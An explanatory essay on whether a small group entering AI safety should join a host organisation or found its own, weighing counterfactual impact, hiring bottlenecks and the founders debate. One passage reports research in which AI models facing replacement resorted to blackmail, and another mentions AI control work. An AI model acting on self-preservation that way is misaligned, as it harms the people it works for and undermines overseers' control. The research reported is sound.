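# Joining an established AI safety organisation or working independently: how a small group can decide

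## The choice and the options open to a small group

AI safety is the research, policy work and campaigning that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the misuse of AI models and a loss of human control over them. Many people enter the field individually, through a job or a training programme. Others enter as a small group of two to about ten people who already work together, or intend to, without the backing of an established organisation. Such a group can join an organisation that already does much of what the group wants to do, or it can pursue its own plan.

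A hypothetical group of four has two machine-learning engineers, a security researcher and a former civil servant. They want to test whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) stay within the permissions their users give them, and publish the results for regulators. They have a rough prototype and enough savings for six months. In the same city, a non-profit with thirty staff already runs similar tests. It has agreements with two AI companies for early access to their models and is advertising two vacancies. The non-profit is a possible *host*, an established organisation that a group might join or work under.

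### Six options

Independence comes in degrees, so the four have more than two choices. From the least independent to the most:

1. The members apply for jobs singly. The host picks the people it wants for the posts it has. With two vacancies, at most two of the four get in, and the plan survives only as far as their new managers like it.
2. The host takes the team whole. All four become employees and go on working together, perhaps on their own plan as a new line of work. The host's management can still redirect them or split them up.
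3. The group becomes a chapter of a campaign organisation. It uses the parent body's name, materials and contacts and organises its own local activities, usually unpaid. This fits a plan for public outreach better than a plan for testing models.
4. The group runs a sponsored project. An existing legal body receives the money and employs the staff, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship, while the group directs the work.
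5. The group collaborates under contract. It stays separate and agrees with the host on one piece of work, such as a set of test tasks for a fixed fee.
6. The group founds an organisation, with its own legal form, board, funders and payroll.

This order is approximate, since a chapter with an inattentive parent organisation may have more freedom than a project with a strict sponsor. A group can also change its arrangement later. A contract can lead to an offer to hire the whole team, and a sponsored project can become a separate organisation.

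### Terms for comparing them

A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which a group expects its plan to lead to the result it wants. The four might expect their tests to catch agents exceeding their permissions, regulators to read the results, and companies to fix the fault before release. Research agendas in the field often include such a chain. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a catalogue of research directions, gives one for "pragmatic interpretability" (using simple tools for looking inside a model on practical safety problems). Its steps are roughly that researchers apply their skills to concrete problems, this quickly yields tools for monitoring and control, and the tools help to detect faults such as hidden goals. Writing the chain down shows where an option would strengthen or break it. The host in the example already has access to unreleased models, which the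 four lack.

*Tractability* is how much progress on a problem one can expect from a given amount of extra work. Testing agent behaviour is fairly tractable if four more person-years would double the range of behaviour that testers can check reliably, and much less so if every test becomes useless when the next model comes out. *Marginal value* is the value that one more unit of a resource adds, such as one more researcher or organisation. The host's first security researcher may be worth more to it than its tenth engineer, even if the engineer is more talented.

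*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if the group acts and what would have happened otherwise. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field, but many of those would have got there without a course. 80,000 Hours estimates that if the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to enter the field, the effect equals nearly 100 careers. The arithmetic is right (1,000 minus 1,000/1.1 is about 91), but the 10% is assumed rather than measured. 80,000 Hours also does the same kind of work as BlueDot, so it has an interest in that work looking worthwhile. The example still shows that counterfactual impact can be much smaller than the gross figure.

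That fall usually has two causes, replaceability and displacement. *Replaceability* is the extent to which someone else would have done the same work if the group had not. If the host's second choice for a vacancy is nearly as good as the engineer it hires, the engineer adds little by accepting. *Displacement* is the loss elsewhere when a group takes money, staff or attention that others would have used. If the four win a grant that would otherwise have gone to the host, the tests the host can no longer afford count against the group.

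### One baseline for every option

It is easy to measure each option from a different starting point without noticing. Suppose the host would complete ten tests a year if the four did something else entirely, a figure that already includes the work of whoever it would hire in their place. If the four join, it completes thirteen. If they found their own organisation, they complete five tests themselves, but a funder moves a grant from the host to them, and the host drops to seven. (All the numbers are invented.)

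Founding leads to twelve tests in total and joining to thirteen, so measured from the same ten, founding adds two and joining adds three. A founder might mistakenly reason that five tests of their own beat three extra tests at the host. This measures the new organisation's output from seven, the host's level after losing the grant, but measures the output from joining from ten. An enthusiast for joining can err just as badly by taking credit for all thirteen tests because the group's four members would belong to the team that ran them.

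The point is simple in symbols. Let V(A) and V(B) be the total value of the outcome under two options, and let *b* be the value of the baseline. Then

[V(A) − *b*] − [V(B) − *b*] = V(A) − V(B),

and the baseline drops out. If the group measures A from *b*₁ and B from *b*₂ instead, its answer is off by *b*₂ − *b*₁. In the example that error is three tests, enough to turn a deficit of one into an apparent lead of two.

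A natural baseline is that the four stay in their present jobs while the host goes on hiring and fundraising as usual. Every option then has to cover the same period and the time of all four people. This matters most when members apply for jobs individually. If the host hires two of them, a comparison that leaves out what the other two do next will make that option look better than it is.

The same method would favour founding if the loss to the host were smaller, or if there were a fifth test task that only the newcomers would think of, so none of this shows that joining is better.

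The common baseline also explains why the importance of AI safety work does not settle the choice. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* argues that advanced AI could transform society very fast, that this would bring severe risks, and that work to reduce those risks is tractable but neglected. If all of this is true, the four have a reason to work on AI safety rather than, say, better accounting software. But the argument supports all six options about equally, so it drops out of the comparison much as *b* did. Importance affects the choice only where the options lead to different work, for instance if the host would hire the engineers and put them on a project that matters less than their own.

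### How many people already do this work

The most detailed public tally of the field, from September 2025, lists about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, which combine part-time posts into whole ones) in technical research at 67 active organisations, and about 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work at 49. For 2022, the same compiler estimated about 300 in technical and 100 in non-technical work, or 400 in total. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, from January 2023, also gives a figure of about 400 people, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, plus about 800 in complementary roles.

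These figures are rough. For the 2025 tally, the compiler searched for organisations with a search engine and an AI research tool, checked their websites, team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made an intuitive guess at each headcount. Part of the apparent growth since 2022 comes from a longer list of organisations. The growth curve also uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, which inflates the early years and so probably makes growth look slower than it was.

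The larger problem is coverage, because the compiler counted only people at organisations with a recognisable safety programme. That leaves out university researchers who do such work without the label, and many groups in China. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, where the tally has 10. Some counts are too high instead. A member of a Cambridge centre listed at 25 thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Conference papers suggest that the omissions are large. A language model classified the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, and the share it labelled as safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Yet of 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the project could retrieve, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. The project could miss links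 buried deep in a paper, but probably not enough to account for the other 804.

A newer headcount covers only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reprints a Bloomberg column from March 2026. The columnist asked the London firm Glass.ai to count the companies' safety staff after they had declined to give numbers. Glass.ai identified 373 people among more than 11,000 employees, using LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It counted 119 at Anthropic, compared with 40 technical staff in the 2025 tally, but it used a much wider definition, which included people working on security, temporary fellows and even people who report software flaws for a reward. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply better ones.

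80,000 Hours says that "only a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend), though he says that newer estimates his former organisation commissioned remain unpublished. The field seems to have a little over a thousand people in dedicated organisations, or a few thousand on a broader definition.

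For the four, how staff are distributed across organisations matters more than the total. In the first published version of the 2025 list, 39 of the 70 technical entries had five people or fewer, so a team of four would be an ordinary size for this field. Testing is more concentrated, with three organisations listed under evaluations and about 100 FTEs between them. Newcomers are also arriving fast. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by two training organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that about 2,000 research fellows will complete programmes in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. The number of research fellows is over three times the technical headcount of a year earlier, although experienced staff remain scarce.

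### What joining means in different places

A company safety team can work on models before release and can sometimes change them directly, but the company decides what the team studies, what it publishes and whether it continues to exist. OpenAI announced its "Superalignment" team in 2023, promising 20% of the company's computing power for safety research, and dissolved it within a year, according to Mint. In autumn 2026 Zvi reported in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned in protest, and that the company had dismissed three safety researchers. Zvi, a persistent critic of the companies, credits Anthropic with considerable effort on its safety culture but finds the results insufficient there as well. If the four's plan depends on regulators trusting the tests because outsiders ran them, it won't work if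 they take jobs at the company being tested.

Government institutes offer official standing. The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest entry in the 2025 technical list, at about 50 FTEs, with another 25 in governance; the European AI Office has about 50. Governments usually fill posts one by one, and some posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree. In a group of mixed nationality, some members may therefore be unable to apply.

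Among non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models, had about 31 and 19 FTEs in the same list. All the options except a campaign chapter are at least conceivable at organisations of this size. But four new people would enlarge METR by about an eighth, and an organisation that small can hardly treat taking on a ready-made team as routine hiring. The list also includes university research groups, which people generally join as students or research staff, again one at a time.

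Volunteer and campaign groups are the easiest to join. Ben and Severin, two organisers who surveyed such groups in 2025, judged PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, best equipped to absorb newcomers. It had local groups, an online community and small grants for members' projects. Ben and Severin ran sessions in that online community, so they knew PauseAI best and had a stake in its growth. They found ControlAI's plan of lobbying legislators more convincing, but ControlAI had only begun to build the capacity to take in many volunteers. Encode, an organisation of school and college students, let newcomers join a chapter or start one. For the four in the example, a chapter would give the former civil servant a ready audience but offer the engineers very little, and all four would still need another source of income.

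## Estimating what joining would add

The most natural host for the four is the non-profit with thirty staff. An estimate of what they would add there starts from H, the number of tests the host would complete in a year if it left its vacancies empty. If the four join, they complete G more, using the host's computers, contacts and access to models. Someone on the existing staff has to set their priorities and read their drafts, and so completes M fewer tests. The host's total is then H + G − M.

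If the four stay in their present jobs, the host hires other people, who add R, and its total is H + R. When the four take the posts, those other people find something else to do, and D is whatever they add to AI safety there. The value of joining, J, is the difference between the two outcomes:

J = (H + G − M + D) − (H + R) = G − M − R + D.

H drops out, so the four don't need to know how productive the host is as a whole.

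R should be net of supervision, because the other recruits need a manager too. If the host pays four salaries where it had planned for two, R should also include whatever it would have bought with the extra money. D is harder to estimate. If a rejected candidate fills a post that would otherwise stay empty, she adds everything she does there, but if she beats another applicant to it, she adds only the difference between the two, and that applicant may in turn displace someone else. Where candidates far outnumber posts, this chain usually ends with somebody who leaves the field or never gets in, and D is small.

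In the earlier example, the host completed ten tests without the four and thirteen with them. These totals fit H = 8, G = 6, M = 1, R = 2 and D = 0. The table varies these invented figures.

| Situation | G | M | R | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Strong rivals who find no other post in the field | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong rivals who find good posts elsewhere | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
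| Posts that would stay empty for lack of applicants | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Posts that would stay empty for lack of managers | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Host takes only the two engineers | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

Joining can still be worthwhile when the rivals are strong. Only R − D counts against the four, which is how much more the rivals would have done at this host than they do elsewhere. D nearly cancels R if the rivals are senior people with three other offers. But if they are able newcomers with no other offer, the host has swapped one good team for another and the field has gained nothing.

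An empty post is the best case if nobody suitable has applied. If the host would have found someone after six months, half of a year's R comes back into the estimate. But a post can also be empty because nobody has time to supervise the person who fills it. If the four join then, they use up supervision time the host is already short of, which is why M rises to 4 in the table.

If the host takes only the two engineers, G falls from 6 to 2, although half the group still joins. The security researcher is no longer there to think of ways an agent might exceed its permissions, and nobody asks which results a regulator could use. The host would have done slightly better with its other candidates, and the two members left behind return to their old jobs and add nothing. So the four should estimate G for the people the host would actually take. A group that has never finished anything together loses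 less by being split up, and its members may work better with new colleagues.

### How hard the posts are to fill

R depends on whom the host could recruit instead. The fullest recent evidence comes from MATS, a non-profit that runs research fellowships in AI safety. In the fourth quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. They described plenty of talented juniors and too few senior people to guide them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations look for recruits who need very little supervision. They also trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague whose standards they know, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. If nobody at the host knows the four or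 their former supervisors, the group may get no offer, however large G would have been.

The interviewees said AI automation has raised the bar further. Senior engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by AI tools. Juniors more often accept it, and somebody has to rewrite it later, which lowers a junior's G and raises M. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution, and more people who can judge which research is worth doing and direct AI systems to do it.

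Teichman describes the study as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and held fewer interviews about governance. It did not formally check how well its similar 2024 report had predicted demand. MATS also has a stake in the conclusions, since it trains newcomers and the report ends by asking for donations. That is a reason for caution about its recommendations, several of which amount to better fellowships. It is less of a reason to doubt the main finding, that employers struggle to absorb junior people, because MATS gains little by reporting it.

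A review of published material on hiring, compiled in late April 2026, describes the same imbalance. The compiler expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, close to the estimate from Kairos and Constellation, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a figure from the compiler's own unpublished research. The compiler was new to the field and relied heavily on MATS, so the review is only weak confirmation of the MATS study. The low acceptance rates also don't show that the rejected applicants were good enough. Many programmes took fewer people than they had room for, so either few applicants met the standard or the standard was higher than necessary.

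Job advertisements provide a check independent of interviews. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only 6%, about four roles, were classed as early-career, based on a word such as "intern" or "fellow" in the title or a stated minimum of no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles, and most of the remaining titles did not indicate a level. Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median was four.

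The sample leaves out unadvertised posts and organisations whose listings a program cannot read. A snapshot also over-represents posts that are slow to fill, since a post that stays open for six months is six times as likely to appear in it as one that stays open for one month. This may inflate the share of senior posts. If senior posts do stay open longer, likely reasons include slow hiring procedures and a shortage of suitable people. A shortage would mean a low R for anyone who can fill them.

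An organisation can receive many applications and still be short of suitable people. In a further set of 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters, one organisation reported 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who looked qualified to advance. But another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in trial work. These counts therefore don't determine R, which depends on how well the person the host finally chose would have done the job. Most of the 18 professionals had come forward after the interviewers published an earlier article on the subject, so people with a grievance about hiring are probably over-represented.

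### Why a manager is harder to replace than a junior team

For a junior researcher who adds one test a year and has 20 equally able rivals, G is 1, R is about 1 and J is close to zero. Now suppose the host can pay five juniors but has nobody to supervise them. Someone who can manage all five makes five tests possible, even if she is a less gifted researcher than any of them. If the host could not have found another manager, R is close to zero, and she adds the five tests minus whatever the juniors would have done elsewhere.

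How much a host needs such a person depends on its size. In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS held 31 interviews, which were reported by yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues. Organisations with fewer than ten staff seldom needed extra managers, because their founders could usually do that work. As organisations approached 20 staff, they came to strongly need people to manage staff, projects and research. These interviews are more than two years old, but the April 2026 review also found that research managers and senior operations staff were particularly scarce. A lack of senior operations staff can stop an organisation from hiring more researchers.

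A group that includes an experienced manager therefore supplies part of its own supervision. If the security researcher in the example has led a team before, M could be much lower than for four recent graduates, and the host may have nobody else to lead a new line of work.

The former civil servant may also be hard to replace. Teichman's interviewees said the main gap among candidates for governance roles was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. People learn much of that knowledge, such as how to time a proposal or work with people who disagree, only by doing the job. But if the two vacancies are for engineers, the host will pass over this member and take the two it could most easily have found elsewhere.

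A host may value a group's labour more than its plan. Most small technical organisations in 2024 were built around one person's ideas, yams and colleagues found, and had very little demand for people with new research agendas. They wanted people who could quickly run experiments on their existing agenda. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations in the newer MATS study expected people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. That is a forecast, so for now the four should assume that the host wants them mainly for its own tests unless it says otherwise.

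### What a host supplies

G can be much larger than what the group would produce alone, because a host supplies things that are expensive or impossible to buy. For example, MATS (2026) offered each fellow in its ten-week autumn programme $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals, travel and a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. At those rates, four people would need $52,000 a month before rent. Their savings might cover groceries for six months, but not the $32,000 a month for computing.

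The value of mentors is harder to estimate. In OpenAI's pilot fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, outside researchers work closely with staff mentors. Anthropic has a similar arrangement and cites its fellows' research. In one project, fellows studied how models from several companies behave when they face replacement or a conflict of goals, and found that the models resorted to harmful actions, including blackmail. In another, a "teacher" model that liked owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to like owls too, but only when both came from the same base model. Anthropic chose these projects to promote its programme, so they show what a fellowship can produce at its best rather than what it typically produces.

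Access to unreleased models matters most if the plan depends on changing a model before release. Some work is possible only inside an AI company, according to the MATS study. A safeguard in a product has to reduce harmful output without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right, and outsiders cannot study that trade-off. But companies tend to give this work to engineers they already employ, so joining a company's safety team doesn't guarantee the chance to do it.

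Joining could also save time on administration. If one of the four spent half her time on payroll, contracts and accounts, the group would lose an eighth of its working time. At the host, somebody else already does this work.

Providing any of these things uses the host's resources. Unless a funder pays for more computing time, whatever the four use leaves less for other staff. M should include that loss and the hours spent managing the four. The group should also count an advantage only if it could not get it from outside. If the host would share its early access under contract, that access is not a reason to take jobs there.

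### Why hosts do not simply grow

Hosts may not have room for everyone who could contribute, even if they can make people much more productive. Marius Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that joining an existing organisation is normally much wiser than starting one, but that existing AI safety organisations were not growing fast enough to absorb the available talent. He had just founded an AI safety organisation himself, and warned readers that he was biased.

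One limit is how many people the host can manage. Suppose nobody can supervise more than five people well. A director alone can then lead an organisation of six, and a director with five managers can lead one of 31 (1 + 5 + 25). The host has thirty staff, so it has room for one more person, and a team of four fits only if one of them manages the other three. Real limits are softer, but going past them requires another layer of managers, and the field is short of managers. MATS found that some larger organisations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount rules prevented them from hiring.

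Larger organisations also find it harder to change course. A team of four can drop a bad idea quickly. A host that has hired ten people for their skill in one kind of research would have to retrain them or let them go if it abandoned that research, so it may continue longer than it should.

Sharing a reputation with the host would also constrain the group. If the four publish a careless accusation against an AI company, the host could lose the early access that everyone else's tests depend on. A sensible host will therefore want to review their reports before publication, and the more teams it has, the more reports its senior staff must read. For the same reason, it may turn down a risky but worthwhile project that an independent group could attempt without endangering anyone else's work.

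*AI safety undervalues founders* adds a cultural explanation from a co-director of MATS, who argues that the field gives more status to researchers than to people who build organisations. This pushes out would-be founders and managers, on this account, and slows the growth of research organisations. The author calls the essay mostly "hot takes" and discloses an interest as a founder. The growth figures don't show how much existing organisations have been held back. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the September 2025 tally, has the number of non-technical organisations and their total staff both growing by about 30% a year, as they would if the field grew only by adding new organisations, but it would miss most of the growth inside organisations because it estimates past staff sizes from present ones.

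Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tried to grow quickly and then shrank. Shlegeris and Greenblatt, in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recall that it had about six staff in mid-2021 and planned to double its technical staff every six months. It managed the first doubling by January 2022 and had around 20 people by the middle of that year, many interns or part-timers. Redwood's leaders then lost faith in interpretability (looking inside models), one of its main lines of research. Some staff left because they still believed in it, others left partly because Shlegeris was not optimistic about keeping them, and a separate project lost its staff when it went badly. By the time Redwood wrote its first paper on AI control (safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to get round them) in 2023, it had four full-time staff.

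For a while, Shlegeris and Greenblatt considered closing Redwood and going to work at AI companies. Employees who asked about job security were told they had none at all. Redwood later grew again and had 12 full-time staff when the two recorded the podcast.

Shlegeris concludes that an organisation should work out what it wants to do before hiring a lot of people. He also thinks a larger staff would have worked far better if either of two strong researchers who nearly joined had done so. Greenblatt is less sure, because one of the two had not yet learned much of what he knows now. Another of Redwood's leaders, replying to public criticism, said that growing too fast was the organisation's most important mistake and had strained inexperienced managers.

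These are insiders' accounts of a single organisation, and disappointing research contributed to the departures as much as the pace of hiring did. Still, a host's plan to grow does not guarantee anyone a job. The four should estimate J over the time they expect to stay, allowing for the chance that the host drops their line of work after a year.

### Questions to put to a host

The host knows more about M and R than the group does, and it has little reason to volunteer either. The four can ask:

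- *Whom would you hire if we said no, and when could they start?* A host won't give names, but it can say how many people in the last round it would gladly have employed. It counts against joining if several nearly as good could start next month, especially if they have no other prospects in the field.
- *Who would supervise us, and what would that person stop doing?* The worst answer is that they will work it out later. A director who already supervises eight people is not much better.
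- *Would you take all four of us, and keep us together for a year?* If the host wants only two, the group should redo the estimate with only those two in G. A paid trial of about four weeks, a format that some organisations suggested to MATS for individual candidates, would show both sides how the whole team works before anyone resigns from a job.
- *What would we be working on in the third month?* If the answer is the host's backlog, the four should value the backlog rather than their own plan. That may still be a good reason to join if the backlog matters more.
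- *Would your agreements with the AI companies cover us?* Early access adds nothing to G if the companies approve each person separately and might refuse, or if the agreements cover only other projects.
- *Who decides whether our results come out?* The four's plan relies on regulators reading the tests. It fails if a company can block publication, or if the host's own review usually takes until after the model's release.
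- *How long is the money for our posts secure, and what happened to the staff the last time you changed direction?* Six months of funding is a poor exchange for four steady jobs, and so is a history of hiring in a rush and then shrinking.
- *When will you decide?* One of the professionals in the 25 interviews went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. The four have savings for six.

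## Whether the field needs another organisation

If the host cannot take the four, or wants only two of them, they should found their own organisation only if the field needs it. The best-known argument that the field needs more organisations is Hobbhahn's 2023 essay, *There should be more AI safety orgs*. Hobbhahn argues that existing organisations turn away many capable people and grow too slowly to take them in later, and that little is lost if a new organisation fails.

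He had recently founded Apollo Research when he wrote this, but he accepts that joining an existing organisation is normally wiser. He writes that even people who already work at one and wonder about leaving should stay in nearly all cases. He argues that AI safety's circumstances are not normal, a claim that depends on the three premises.

### The people whom organisations turn away

Hobbhahn guessed that there were between two and twenty times as many capable people as places. The low figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting work, and the high figure covers those who could do so within half a year, given a decent mentor. He admits that he had no solid method and based his guess on Apollo's first hiring round, the people he had seen other organisations and training programmes reject, and what employers told him about applicants they lacked the money or mentors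 to take.

The two ends of the range reflect different shortages. If twenty people compete for each place, two of them could start almost at once, and the other eighteen need months of mentoring. A new organisation run by juniors would give those eighteen jobs but no mentor. One reader of the essay asked why the advertised salaries were so high if talent was so plentiful. Employers were probably bidding for senior people, while the surplus was of juniors.

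Another reader objected that the essay says little about universities, which produce most AI research. Most of the safety papers from 2026 conferences had no confirmed link to a known safety organisation, which supports this objection. Some of the people Apollo or Anthropic rejected may be doing safety work at universities.

The premise still holds for juniors in 2026. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage), according to a comment by its co-director under *AI safety undervalues founders*. The premise mostly fails for experienced managers and research leads, because employers say they cannot find enough of them.

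### How fast existing organisations grow

For the second premise, Hobbhahn based his target on the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000. He estimated that between 100 and 500 people were working full-time on preventing misalignment, so a comparable effort would need roughly a thousand times as many. To reach that size by 2040, the field would have to grow tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected transformative AI sooner and wanted tenfold growth every two years. He thought a handful of existing organisations could perhaps manage tenfold growth in four years, but not in two.

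The field has grown more slowly than any of these. If it went from about 400 people in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, it was on course to grow tenfold in just under seven years, even counting the organisations founded in the meantime. So existing organisations have grown too slowly for Hobbhahn's target, but the target itself is much less certain. Hobbhahn labels this part of the essay as fairly speculative, and nobody knows whether AI safety needs as many people as a Moon landing. Employers now also expect AI systems to take over much of the routine research work, which makes headcount a poorer measure of capacity than it was in 2023.

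Even if the field should grow faster, founding a new organisation may not be the way to achieve that. Hobbhahn believed that existing organisations were hiring slowly enough that a founder could build a team faster than a manager inside one of them. A critic questioned this because companies of different sizes tend to grow at similar percentage rates, so large ones add more people. If the host, with its thirty staff, grows by 20% in a year, it adds six people. The four would have to grow by 150% to add as many.

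Apollo's growth supports Hobbhahn's argument, since it had about 19 full-time-equivalent staff two years after the essay. Most new organisations don't get that far. The 39 technical groups in the 2025 list with five people or fewer employed at most 195 people between them, so over two-thirds of the technical staff worked at larger organisations. A new organisation relieves the shortage of jobs only if it is one of the few that grow, and the four can't count on that.

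Established organisations were also still raising money in 2026. The training organisation Kairos announced in September that it had raised $50 million, according to a forum listing under *Building the field of AI safety*. By contrast, *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, which introduced a list of sponsors, incubators and investors in April 2026, says the field seems "at least partly bottlenecked by a lack of orgs". This is weak support for founding new organisations, because the list's makers compiled it largely at the suggestion of Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS and the best-known advocate of more founders.

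### What a failed attempt costs

Hobbhahn thinks that little would be lost even if more than half of new organisations failed. Many of their staff could not otherwise have worked on AI safety. When an organisation closes, its staff have learned something and can apply for jobs at other organisations.

This partly conflicts with the first premise. If established organisations reject most capable applicants, they will again reject many of the people who come from a failed organisation. A year of experience will improve those people's chances only if somebody at the failed organisation could teach them, or if they finished work that an employer can judge.

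What the field gives up for a new organisation also depends on who starts it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the organisation has a 30% chance of adding ten tests a year and otherwise adds none, an average of three. If the founders have no other way into the field, the field gains those three tests, minus whatever the same grant would have funded elsewhere. The four people in the example would add three by joining the host, so the field gains nothing on average if they start their own organisation. If a team's leader could make five tests possible by managing the host's juniors, the field loses two on average.

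One reader put that last case to Hobbhahn, objecting that capable founders could be senior managers instead and guessing that most of them would do more good that way. Hobbhahn answered that it depends on how much the host would let them manage, how far their plan differs from what the host does, and how fast the field has to grow. Another reader added that many people live in countries without an AI safety organisation and cannot move. This is a good reply for a group in such a country, but the four have a host in their own city.

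Critics of the essay also argued that good research plans and people who can lead and mentor are scarcer than organisations. Hobbhahn accepts that mentors are scarce, but says that every senior researcher was once a junior and that people learn to lead research by trying. A new group can spend its first year replicating published work or taking on projects that other organisations want to hand over, while developing its own ideas.

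With AI coding tools, a small team can replicate a paper faster than in 2023, but so can the host organisation, and employers now value replication work less. The case for founding a new organisation in 2026 therefore depends more on having a distinct plan than it did when Hobbhahn wrote.

He also considers the view that a few exceptional researchers produce most of the value and find jobs anyway. He replies that nobody can reliably pick them out in advance, and that the same reasoning would justify stopping the field's growth at 500 people, 10,000 or a million. This is a fair defence of a larger field, but a particular group can't use it to decide whether to found an organisation or join one.

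### The dispute over founders

In November 2025 Kidd renewed the case with *AI safety undervalues founders*. He argues that a researcher adds her own work, while a founder recruits, trains and places many other people. Applications to MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year from would-be mentors and 1.8-fold from would-be fellows, but the number of researchers deployed was growing by only 25% a year. Kidd wants the field to be 10 to 100 times larger within eight years, which would take annual growth of 33% to 78%. At 25%, it would be only six times larger.

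A commenter added that the usual test of replaceability works differently for founders. Someone who takes a job should compare herself with the next-best candidate, but a founder should ask whether the organisation would exist without her. This is correct but incomplete, because another group may be about to start a similar organisation, and the staff could have worked elsewhere. If ten people each do one unit of work at the new organisation and would each have done 0.8 elsewhere, the founder has added two units rather than ten.

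The sharpest critic in the long discussion under the essay was Oliver Habryka of the forum LessWrong. He has a part in the field's funding himself: Chen, in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, introduces a conversation about Habryka's plans for a better grant-making platform. Habryka favours more organisations but found Kidd's arguments for them weak. Anyone who only wants the field to grow, he wrote, should go to a large organisation such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb a great deal of talent. (He thinks the consequences would often be bad, so he wasn't recommending it.)

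Habryka thinks new organisations are valuable when the people who run them understand the problem well. A start-up that misjudges its customers finds out by losing money, but an AI safety non-profit can follow a mistaken plan for years as long as its funders like it. Its founders therefore need the judgement to catch mistakes themselves. Habryka wants them to develop that judgement first, and to show it by writing in public or by working under someone who has it. If enthusiasts simply encourage young people to found something, he expects many to end up selling AI companies products with only a vague connection to safety.

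Neel, a researcher who mentors for MATS, also thought that founders should usually have experience in the field, because they constantly have to decide what matters most, with no mentor to defer to and often no clear sign when they get it wrong. He struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. When somebody asked about Apollo, Kidd named its chief operating officer, who had joined shortly after the start, but another commenter replied that this person had no visible background in AI safety. Apollo may therefore be an exception, but nobody in the exchange settled the question.

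A third critic, Jeremy, doubted the multiplier itself. He wrote that people whom a founder recruits tend to drift from the important problem to easier work that does no good, though he later called his comment low-effort and "without argument". Someone who had helped recruit for another institute around 2019 gave an example of recruiting that did harm. The participant he had most clearly influenced went on to a job at OpenAI making models more capable.

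Kidd answered most of this in the comments:

- *On growth through existing organisations:* he doesn't believe that a great founder would do more for the field by working at Anthropic or Google DeepMind than by starting a research organisation or training programme.
- *On judgement first:* founding, like research, is best learned by doing. Neel himself had little experience of mentoring when MATS first approached him, and became one of the field's most important mentors.
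- *On multipliers that do harm:* he estimated that about 2% of MATS alumni were working on AI capabilities at leading companies. He also knew of two start-ups from the field that sell training data to AI companies, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety.

Neel's example supports the other side as much as it supports Kidd's. Neel learned to mentor within a programme that somebody else ran, with colleagues who had seen mentoring succeed and fail, which supports starting at a host. The figure of 150 organisations doesn't help much, because the two sides disagree about which of them do any good. Kidd listed seven that a single incubator had helped to launch. Habryka was excited about two, quite negative about one and neutral or confused about the rest. He offered a bet on how they would turn out, with a panel to judge it after five years. Nobody compared the results of experienced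 and inexperienced founders, though that comparison would be the most useful evidence for settling the dispute.

The two sides disagree less about plans like the four's than about founding in general. When pressed, Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations, and defended learning on the job mainly for training programmes, advocacy and products. The four want to publish research, and none of them has worked in AI safety. By both Kidd's and Neel's standards, they need to have an experienced researcher as a co-founder or spend some time working under one.

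### When a second organisation is a duplicate

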